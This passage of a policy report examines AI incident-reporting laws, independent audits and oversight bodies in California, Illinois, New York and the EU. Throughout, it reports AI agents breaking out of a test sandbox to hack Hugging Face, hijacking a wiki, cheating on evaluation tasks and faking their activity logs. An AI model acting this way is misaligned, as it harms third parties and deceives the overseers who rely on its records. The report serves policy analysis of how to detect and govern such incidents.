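SB 53's exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED read it as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, and their reading fits the words better. OpenAI was testing whether its models could solve set hacking problems in a closed environment. The test was not designed to include an attack on a real company or, as far as anyone has shown, the faking of logs. On KQED's reading, a developer would never have to report what a model did during a test, however far it strayed from the task.

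Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The breach did little financial damage and is a long way from an event that kills 50 people, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But the statutory test is what the behaviour demonstrates, so the small damage doesn't settle whether the element is met. Much depends on the baseline, which the law doesn't specify. The breach revealed a good deal of added danger relative to what OpenAI believed about its sandbox in June, but less relative to what specialists already expected of models that can hack.

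California's officials were less hesitant. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. In Mission Local's account, neither said which element was missing. Bailey likewise concluded that none of the three state laws would have required a report (two of them were not yet in force), while Arnold and Llerena called the answer "far from clear".

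Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their analysis, so he may have based his conclusion on weaker evidence of deception than is now available. Given the faked logs, the first three elements appear to be met, and a court could rule either way on the fourth. The 15-day reporting period may also have started late, since California counts it from the discovery of the incident and a developer might discover the deception only during an investigation.

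Whether the July breach met the reporting threshold made little difference, because a formal report would have added very little to what OpenAI published. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. The threshold matters more when a developer would rather not disclose an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

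### The European answer

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One source of doubt is the Act's gap for internal models. The Next Web points out that, by OpenAI's account, the model chiefly responsible was never released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when it took part, the duty to report could apply because of that model instead. The duty would be harder to establish for an attack carried out entirely by unreleased models.

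The timing also weakened the duty. The Commission could not demand information, request access to models or order recalls until August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion about two and a half weeks earlier. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

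Two other incidents show that the developers and the Commission have settled little about which incidents are severe enough to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, which the public learned only in September from Reuters. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, although nothing had been stolen and nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Next Web observes that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. OpenAI filed no formal report in the RubyGems case, named after a public repository of code for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty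 applies.

The American laws cover very few events. The EU's rules cover more but, unlike the American laws, may not apply to internal models. If an unreleased model made an alarming escape during testing but did no damage, neither system would clearly require the developer to report it.

### Harm or near miss

If a law required reports only after mass casualties, officials would be told about events they would see on the news anyway. Arnold and Llerena would base the requirement on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even if no one was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report, but other incidents would be reportable without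 it.

They also argue that the present test is circular. To decide whether an incident is reportable, a developer has to know whether the model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk. Often it can know this only after the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start. In the July breach, for example, the best evidence of deception came out more than a month after Hugging Face's first announcement.

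Legislators had considered broader lists. According to the National Law Review's summary, New York's RAISE Act, before its amendment in March 2026, covered the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". A broken sandbox easily fits that last phrase. Senator Wiener believes his earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered the breach. But both texts required the incident to show an increased risk of critical harm, so lawyers would have argued about much the same point as they do under SB 53, though not about deception.

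### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground after a similar misunderstanding of the approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

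The American aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by setting up a reporting scheme. NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and close calls, and NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

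The Virginia crash has a plausible parallel in 2026. Irregular activity by OpenAI's agents began to show in May, and within days of the July disclosure Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The three developers evidently shared a weakness, and an early confidential warning from any of them might have led the others to check their sandboxes sooner.

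However, several features of the aviation scheme would be difficult to reproduce. Its reports are easy to keep anonymous because hundreds of thousands of people could have written them. The state laws apply to a small number of companies, so an informed reader could often guess the developer from a description of the incident, even with the name removed. Immunity would also protect a developer less than it protects a pilot, who mainly fears losing a licence, which the regulator can promise not to take. A developer fears lawsuits and the reactions of customers and competitors, over which the regulator has little control.

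Lessons from AI near misses may go out of date faster than lessons from aviation. A confusing approach chart can mislead crews until someone redraws it, and the next crew flies much the same aircraft, but a developer may have replaced a model before anyone has analysed its near miss. Lessons about sandboxes and monitoring probably last longer than lessons about a particular model's behaviour. Aviation also has established standards, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, that help people recognise a near miss, while AI developers have agreed on nothing comparable.

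The design's separation between the body that collects reports and the one that punishes could carry over without much trouble. Current law mostly doesn't separate these roles. Illinois developers will have to send their reports to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to sue them under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The AI Office both receives reports and enforces the AI Act. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice. California separates the two roles, though its emergency office may pass reports to other agencies.

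Separating incident reporting from enforcement also has a drawback. A promise not to punish is reasonable for a tired pilot who misheard an altitude, but much less so for a company that ignored its own monitoring rules to meet a launch date. NASA's confidential scheme works alongside compulsory accident reports and professional crash investigators, so copying it alone would leave out much of what makes flying safe.

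### Trivial reports, blind spots and leaks

The obvious objection to a wider reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month and the agent tries to get round a restriction in one of every 10,000. That company alone would file 1,000 reports a month, most of them repetitive, and a small state office might overlook an important one. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting burden to the event. Police and other responders need to hear of the most serious incidents at once, but a developer could cover many others in periodic summaries, and officials could drop a category once they understand it well. An agency would need the power to adjust the rules, because a legislature could hardly revise the list every few months.

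A more serious objection is that reporting duties, like disclosure duties, can reward companies for knowing less. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, which favours developers that monitor their models badly. The Illinois wording is slightly better because a company that has the relevant facts can't delay reporting by declining to conclude that an incident occurred, but it doesn't require anyone to gather those facts. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies pool their reports anonymously, so that the most diligent company doesn't appear more dangerous than the others.

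Outsiders can fill part of the gap. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which hosts the state's reporting portal, invites both the public and developers to report critical safety incidents in confidence. Hugging Face, which noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI traced it, could have filed a report there. But the law requires Cal OES to review only developers' reports, and leaves review of the public's reports optional.

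Developers also worry about leaks, because a useful report may describe an unrepaired flaw or reveal what an unreleased model can do. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and require or allow officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. The public will get anonymised totals once a year, starting on January 1, 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, a total of zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that someone had not reported one.

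Secrecy can also keep information from officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena object that some states limit the sharing of companies' risk assessments for internal models, even though the federal government handles most national security matters. New York's amended law expressly lets its office share these assessments with other government bodies, while the corresponding provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these assessments. Arnold and Llerena would also share selected reports with allied countries, which the AI Act permits under confidentiality agreements.

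OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but now wants it strengthened. It has a commercial reason for this, whatever its other motives. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. A firm that has already admitted to a breach therefore gains when its competitors must report theirs.

Even under a broad reporting duty, the company would still write its own account of the incident. Bailey asked in July when OpenAI had first learned that its test had escaped, and whether it had found the intrusion itself or heard about it from Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena also asked about the strength of the sandbox and about earlier warning signs. No state's reporting form covers any of these questions, so they want agencies to have investigative powers as well. METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate inside OpenAI, but the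 company set the terms. It limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

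## Independent audits

In an independent audit, someone outside a company checks its conduct or its model against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. METR and Redwood Research did something slightly different after the July breach. They studied how the models had behaved rather than whether OpenAI had met a standard, and OpenAI set the terms. An audit law can take some control over the terms away from the company, and the laws passed so far differ considerably in how much they limit it.

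People use the word "audit" loosely for several other kinds of check. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, for instance how many of 100 hacking problems it solves. Somebody else has to decide whether the result is acceptable. In a red-team exercise, people attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave. These exercises are good at finding flaws, but a team that finds none may have run out of time or ideas. A certification is a statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that a company or product meets a standard. It is often based on an audit, but the customer sees only the certificate. An auditor may use evaluations and red-teaming as evidence but must also compare that evidence with the criteria and sign a conclusion.

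### Conduct, model and use

Audits of generative AI can examine the developer, the model or a particular use of the model, and each needs different access.

| Audit of | Typical question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's conduct | Did it run the tests its safety framework promises, and act on the results? | Internal documents, full test results, records of decisions, interviews with staff |
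| The model | How often does it give a dangerous dose? | The exact version in question; for hidden abilities, also a version that doesn't refuse requests |
| The use | Is this pharmacy's assistant safe with its own prompts, search tool and staff? | The system as deployed, logs of real conversations, the deployer's procedures |

A product can pass one of these audits and fail another. In the pharmacy example, the developer had tested whether the model would help with bioweapons, but never whether it gave correct doses. The developer would pass an audit of its conduct if it had promised only the bioweapons tests. An audit of the model would reveal the wrong doses, but the auditor might judge the error rate tolerable as long as a pharmacist checks each answer. Only an audit of how the pharmacy used the model would reveal that the pharmacy had switched off that check.

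Questioning a model from outside requires little of the developer but limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose an auditor asks a model 3,000 dosing questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. A pharmacy chain that handles a million such questions a year could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers, or more if its customers' questions differ from the test questions.

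### An Illinois audit from start to finish

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to examine its conduct, beginning on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first report could appear well after that date.

An auditor first needs a set of criteria. The Illinois General Assembly's text on the audit refers only to the act's section on safety frameworks, although Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the act. That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a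 different section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them.

Most of the detail in these criteria comes from the developer. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that the audited company did not write, whereas a frontier auditor will mainly compare a company with its own framework. What the auditor checks therefore depends heavily on which framework the company chooses. If OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework in Illinois, as it has in California, the auditor will not be checking a promise to halt development, because that framework does not contain one.

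The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The state doesn't approve auditors. The audit provisions don't limit how many years one firm can serve the same developer, or stop its staff from applying for jobs there.

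The law gives auditors fairly generous access. They get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The statute does not mention interviews or time with the model itself. The draft Great American AI Act would expressly give auditors access to personnel, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

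The auditor then gathers evidence, in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". One sensible method would be to pick a few releases and trace each one back to find out when staff ran the tests, what the scores were, who reviewed them, and whether the safeguards were in place before launch. Final reports alone are poor evidence because they leave out tests that somebody ran and discarded. Automatic records also need to be checked against a second source, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in the July breach.

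In the report's conclusion, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. If such a duty had applied to OpenAI when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment for that model. OpenAI would not have been the only party with both the internal documents and a duty to interpret the rule.

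Publication is the weakest step. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds California allows. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only in redacted form. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from the public-records law, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds might be in the redacted part.

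The developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or even reply to them. However, a material deviation may be a violation, and the attorney general can seek penalties for it. Levi and colleagues point out that the same penalties apply if a developer fails to have the audit done. The first-time maximum of $1 million might be less than the price of a thorough audit, so the larger penalties for repeat violations and the embarrassment probably matter more.

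### California's verification organisations and auditor registry

California considered the same duty earlier and dropped it. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. The California Assembly committee lists several other bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including one on companion chatbots. In July 2026 it found that the state had yet to enact any such requirement for AI. In September the governor signed two laws that regulate the auditors instead.

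SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for earning the title, the application requirements and the procedures for revoking it. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant has the technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the company it assesses. Auditors with the title may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on their findings. They must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding.

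California's SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. If someone sues over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier draft would have set up a commission to write both minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that do much better than the minimum. The final law instead has working groups that help identify standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety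 experts.

Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A study of a model's dangers that is unrelated to legal compliance doesn't appear to count, so the people who do the most technical work may not have to register.

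To register, an auditor files its contact details, its certifications, a description of at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The state must declare that listing an auditor does not mean endorsing it. The rules on conduct are stricter than those in Illinois. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and individuals may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. For 12 months after leaving a company, people may not audit anything they had a material part in there. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are treated as meeting the independence standards. The audit report must list its own limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct to the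 agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

AB 1405 covers compliance audits, while the verification organisations under SB 813 are supposed to be experts in risk and need not audit compliance. CIO Dive blurs this distinction by reporting that SB 813 establishes how these organisations can assess compliance with state law.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

It is too early to know how well the Illinois audits will work, but New York City has required simpler AI audits since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or rank people for hiring and promotion, which could well include a language model that grades CVs. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and notify applicants about the tool.

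These audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could find the audit reports and notices by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The study can't support the claim in PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* that only 18 of the 391 had complied. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision,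 and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may use no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it is arguably worse than a low compliance rate, because an inspector can't tell from the website whether an employer without a report is breaking the law.

Nearly all the reports the students found showed impact ratios above 0.8. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure or because employers with bad results decided that the law didn't cover them.

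Later evidence points the same way. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all audits published up to early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

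*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out some of the historical data if the choice is public. For *Auditing Work* (2024), researchers interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors struggled to obtain data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

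Illinois has avoided the worst of these defects. Its law covers only a handful of companies, defined by training compute and revenue, so a developer could not easily decide in private that it is exempt, and a missing report would be easy to notice. But the law keeps almost all of the vagueness about evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on whether auditors tell the truth studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors, much as developers will in Illinois. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

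In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under that old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Their plants also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Better audits therefore changed how companies behaved, while the evidence on transparency mostly doesn't establish such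 an effect.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risks of AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, while two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces a risk. And Gujarat's regulator could order a polluting plant to close, which gave its owner a strong reason to care what the auditor wrote. The finding about incentives is still at least as relevant to AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when the criteria are vague.

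### How much a clean report is worth

A company with a clean audit report may still have broken the rules. Suppose that 30% of firms break them, and that the auditor catches 80% of those firms and never accuses an innocent one. Out of 1,000 firms, 300 are in breach, and the auditor catches 240 of them. The other 60 get clean reports, as do the 700 compliant firms. The chance that a firm with a clean report is in breach is therefore 60/760, or 7.9%.

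If the auditor instead catches only 12%, roughly the rate that Gujarat's figures for particulates imply (7 out of 59, if every reported breach was real), it catches 36 firms and misses 264. The missed firms make up 27.4% of the 964 that get clean reports. Before the audit, the reader would have put the chance of a breach at 30%, so a clean report barely changes their estimate.

In general, if b is the share of firms in breach and d is the share of those that the auditor catches, the chance that a firm with a clean report is in breach is b(1 − d)/(1 − bd). False alarms barely change this chance, but they make bad reports less reliable. If the stricter auditor also wrongly accuses 10% of honest firms, the chance rises only from 7.9% to 8.7%, but 70 of the 310 firms with a bad report, more than a fifth, are innocent.

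In practice, d is unknown for AI auditors and hard to infer from a published report. A skilled auditor with full access and a careless one who skimmed the documents can write the same sentence about substantial compliance. Readers can't tell the two apart until someone checks a sample of the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Payment, standards and scarce auditors

An auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, and the bans on fees that depend on the result stop only the crudest form of this conflict. Developers have a reason to prefer lenient auditors even if they are confident of their own conduct. Cooley warns clients that a report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. The Gujarat case suggests having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding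 for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois already lets its agency charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of running the act, and a legislature could fund audits the same way. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, because with perhaps five developers and a few competent firms, each auditor would soon be assigned the same company again. But it would still stop a developer from dropping an auditor who had criticised it.

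The lack of standards is harder to fix. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but hardly any exist for frontier safety. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors need agreed procedures and professional discipline before the law relies on them. BSA, a software industry group, made a similar objection to the two Californian laws, telling MLex (2026) that standards were still developing and that a separate state regime would add fragmentation. The objection has some merit, because without a standard an auditor can hardly be wrong, and so can't be negligent. But waiting is also a problem, because people mostly learn what a good audit requires by doing audits. California's working groups and Illinois's first reports will probably have to inform each other,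 but the timing makes this difficult. The first Illinois audits can begin on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before California's registry opens.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states. OpenAI said publicly that it would prefer federally required assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access. A single standard would also mean it didn't have to undergo several slightly different audits.

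Independent auditors are hard to find because the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to. A strict ban on past ties would leave few auditors, while a loose one would let auditors review their friends' work. California's 12-month rule is a reasonable compromise because it covers only people who had a material part in what they would be auditing. Illinois lets an audit firm hire technical experts under contract, so an accounting firm could supply the audit method and rely on the experts for technical knowledge. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time for building the necessary expertise at about a year and a half from the bill's passage. That is short for a new profession, but the initial demand is only a few audits a year. Demand would grow quickly if lawmakers extended the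 audit requirement to companies that merely use AI. Regulating the auditors also costs money. In *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

### Confidentiality and false assurance

A thorough auditor sees things that would help a competitor or an attacker, so some secrecy is unavoidable. The problem in Illinois is that the audited company decides what to keep secret. Anthropic's proposal is better here. Its evaluators would have to protect confidential details such as a model's architecture, but could publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. They would also give an opinion on whether the developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate. Illinois could get much of the benefit with a smaller change,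 by sending the unredacted audit report to the attorney general in confidence.

Finally, people may rely on an audit for more than it covers. In Illinois, a finding of substantial compliance means that a developer followed its own framework during the period under review, but a newspaper, insurer or hospital may easily take it to mean that the model is safe. The developer could have followed a weak framework perfectly, or released a new model shortly after the audit. California's requirement that reports list their limitations helps careful readers, and the federal draft would shorten the time between audits by requiring them twice a year, but neither does much for someone who reads only the developer's summary.

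False assurance would matter less if audits also covered the model. The Californian organisations could do this work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for qualified outsiders to carry out compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants the release of any model that fails to be blocked. A private auditor can refuse to sign but cannot block a release. Under the Illinois law, the developer may release the model anyway and wait to see whether the attorney general objects.

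## Public oversight bodies and their powers

Attorneys general can take a developer to court, which no private auditor can do. Some other public bodies can inspect a model, fine its developer or order the model off the market, while others see only what companies agree to show them. A body's name is not a reliable guide to its powers. The UK's AI Security Institute can't order a developer to take security measures, but in 2023 an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy.

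### From receiving reports to withholding permission

A public body may have any of six powers over generative AI: to receive information, test models, investigate (compel answers and documents), impose fines, order changes or withhold permission. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a body can have a strong power and lack a weaker one. For example, state attorneys general can seek penalties from a developer, but the frontier laws do not let them test its models.

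| Body | How it gets information | Strongest power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers' consent | Advice and publicity |
| US centre for AI testing (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Developers' consent | Advice and publicity |
| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | Reports that the law requires | Reviewing reports and referring them to others |
| State attorneys general | Investigations; in Illinois also incident reports | Asking a court for a penalty |
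| Consumer authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | Compulsory demands for documents | Orders restricting what a company sells |
| European data-protection authorities | Compulsory requests | Bans on processing personal data; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory requests and access to models | Removal from the market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
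| US Commerce Department | Licence applications | Refusing an export licence |

### Testing by consent

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models for dangers such as helping users with weapons or hacking. Developers often give the institute access to models before release, though the law doesn't require them to. The institute can't delay a launch, so a bad test result has an effect only if the developer or a minister acts on it.

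The British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Testing may help developers fix flaws even if the results and criteria are secret, but outsiders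 cannot use it to question those developers.

Relying on consent still has a possible advantage, because a company may show more to testers who can't punish it, much as pilots confess more to NASA than they would to the FAA. But access then depends on the company's goodwill, and a tester who publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. The European Commission experienced both sides of this before it had any power to compel access. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported both). A Commission spokesperson replied that from August the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if necessary. By June, Anthropic had offered the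 EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The approaching deadline may have contributed, but Anthropic could have had other reasons.

### Enforcement in the states

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports and risk summaries, and the attorney general enforces the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and empowering government to verify what they claim. But the law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services test a model or demand the results behind a summary, so officials who doubt a summary have to rely on a whistleblower, an outside researcher or the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers.

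By early December 2026, California had announced no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. No other state could have acted under its own law, because those in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. Critics had publicly argued for two possible cases in California, one over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and one over the July breach. Eleven months without an announced case is weak evidence of lax enforcement, since prosecutors usually investigate in private and a complicated case can take longer than that. But there is not yet any enforcement precedent to deter developers from reading their own safety frameworks loosely.

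### What the AI Office gained in August 2026

The European Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence, from asking questions to removing a model from sale.

Enforcement of the AI Act against a model provider would usually begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Commission can then demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers don't settle the matter, or if its panel of outside scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under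 Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. EU competition authorities often close cases in the same way.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on evaluations. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't easily see which weaknesses they are probing. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market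 before opening proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law. Before imposing a fine, it must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

EU evaluators have much greater access than an Illinois auditor, who may have to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. The Commission chooses the evaluators and must consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with any provider in the past 12 months, although such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out.

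The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to both. The 1% figure comes from Article 99, where it applies to false or incomplete information given to national authorities and certification bodies. A company facing the lower maximum might find it cheaper to hide a serious breach than to reveal it.

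### What it has done with them

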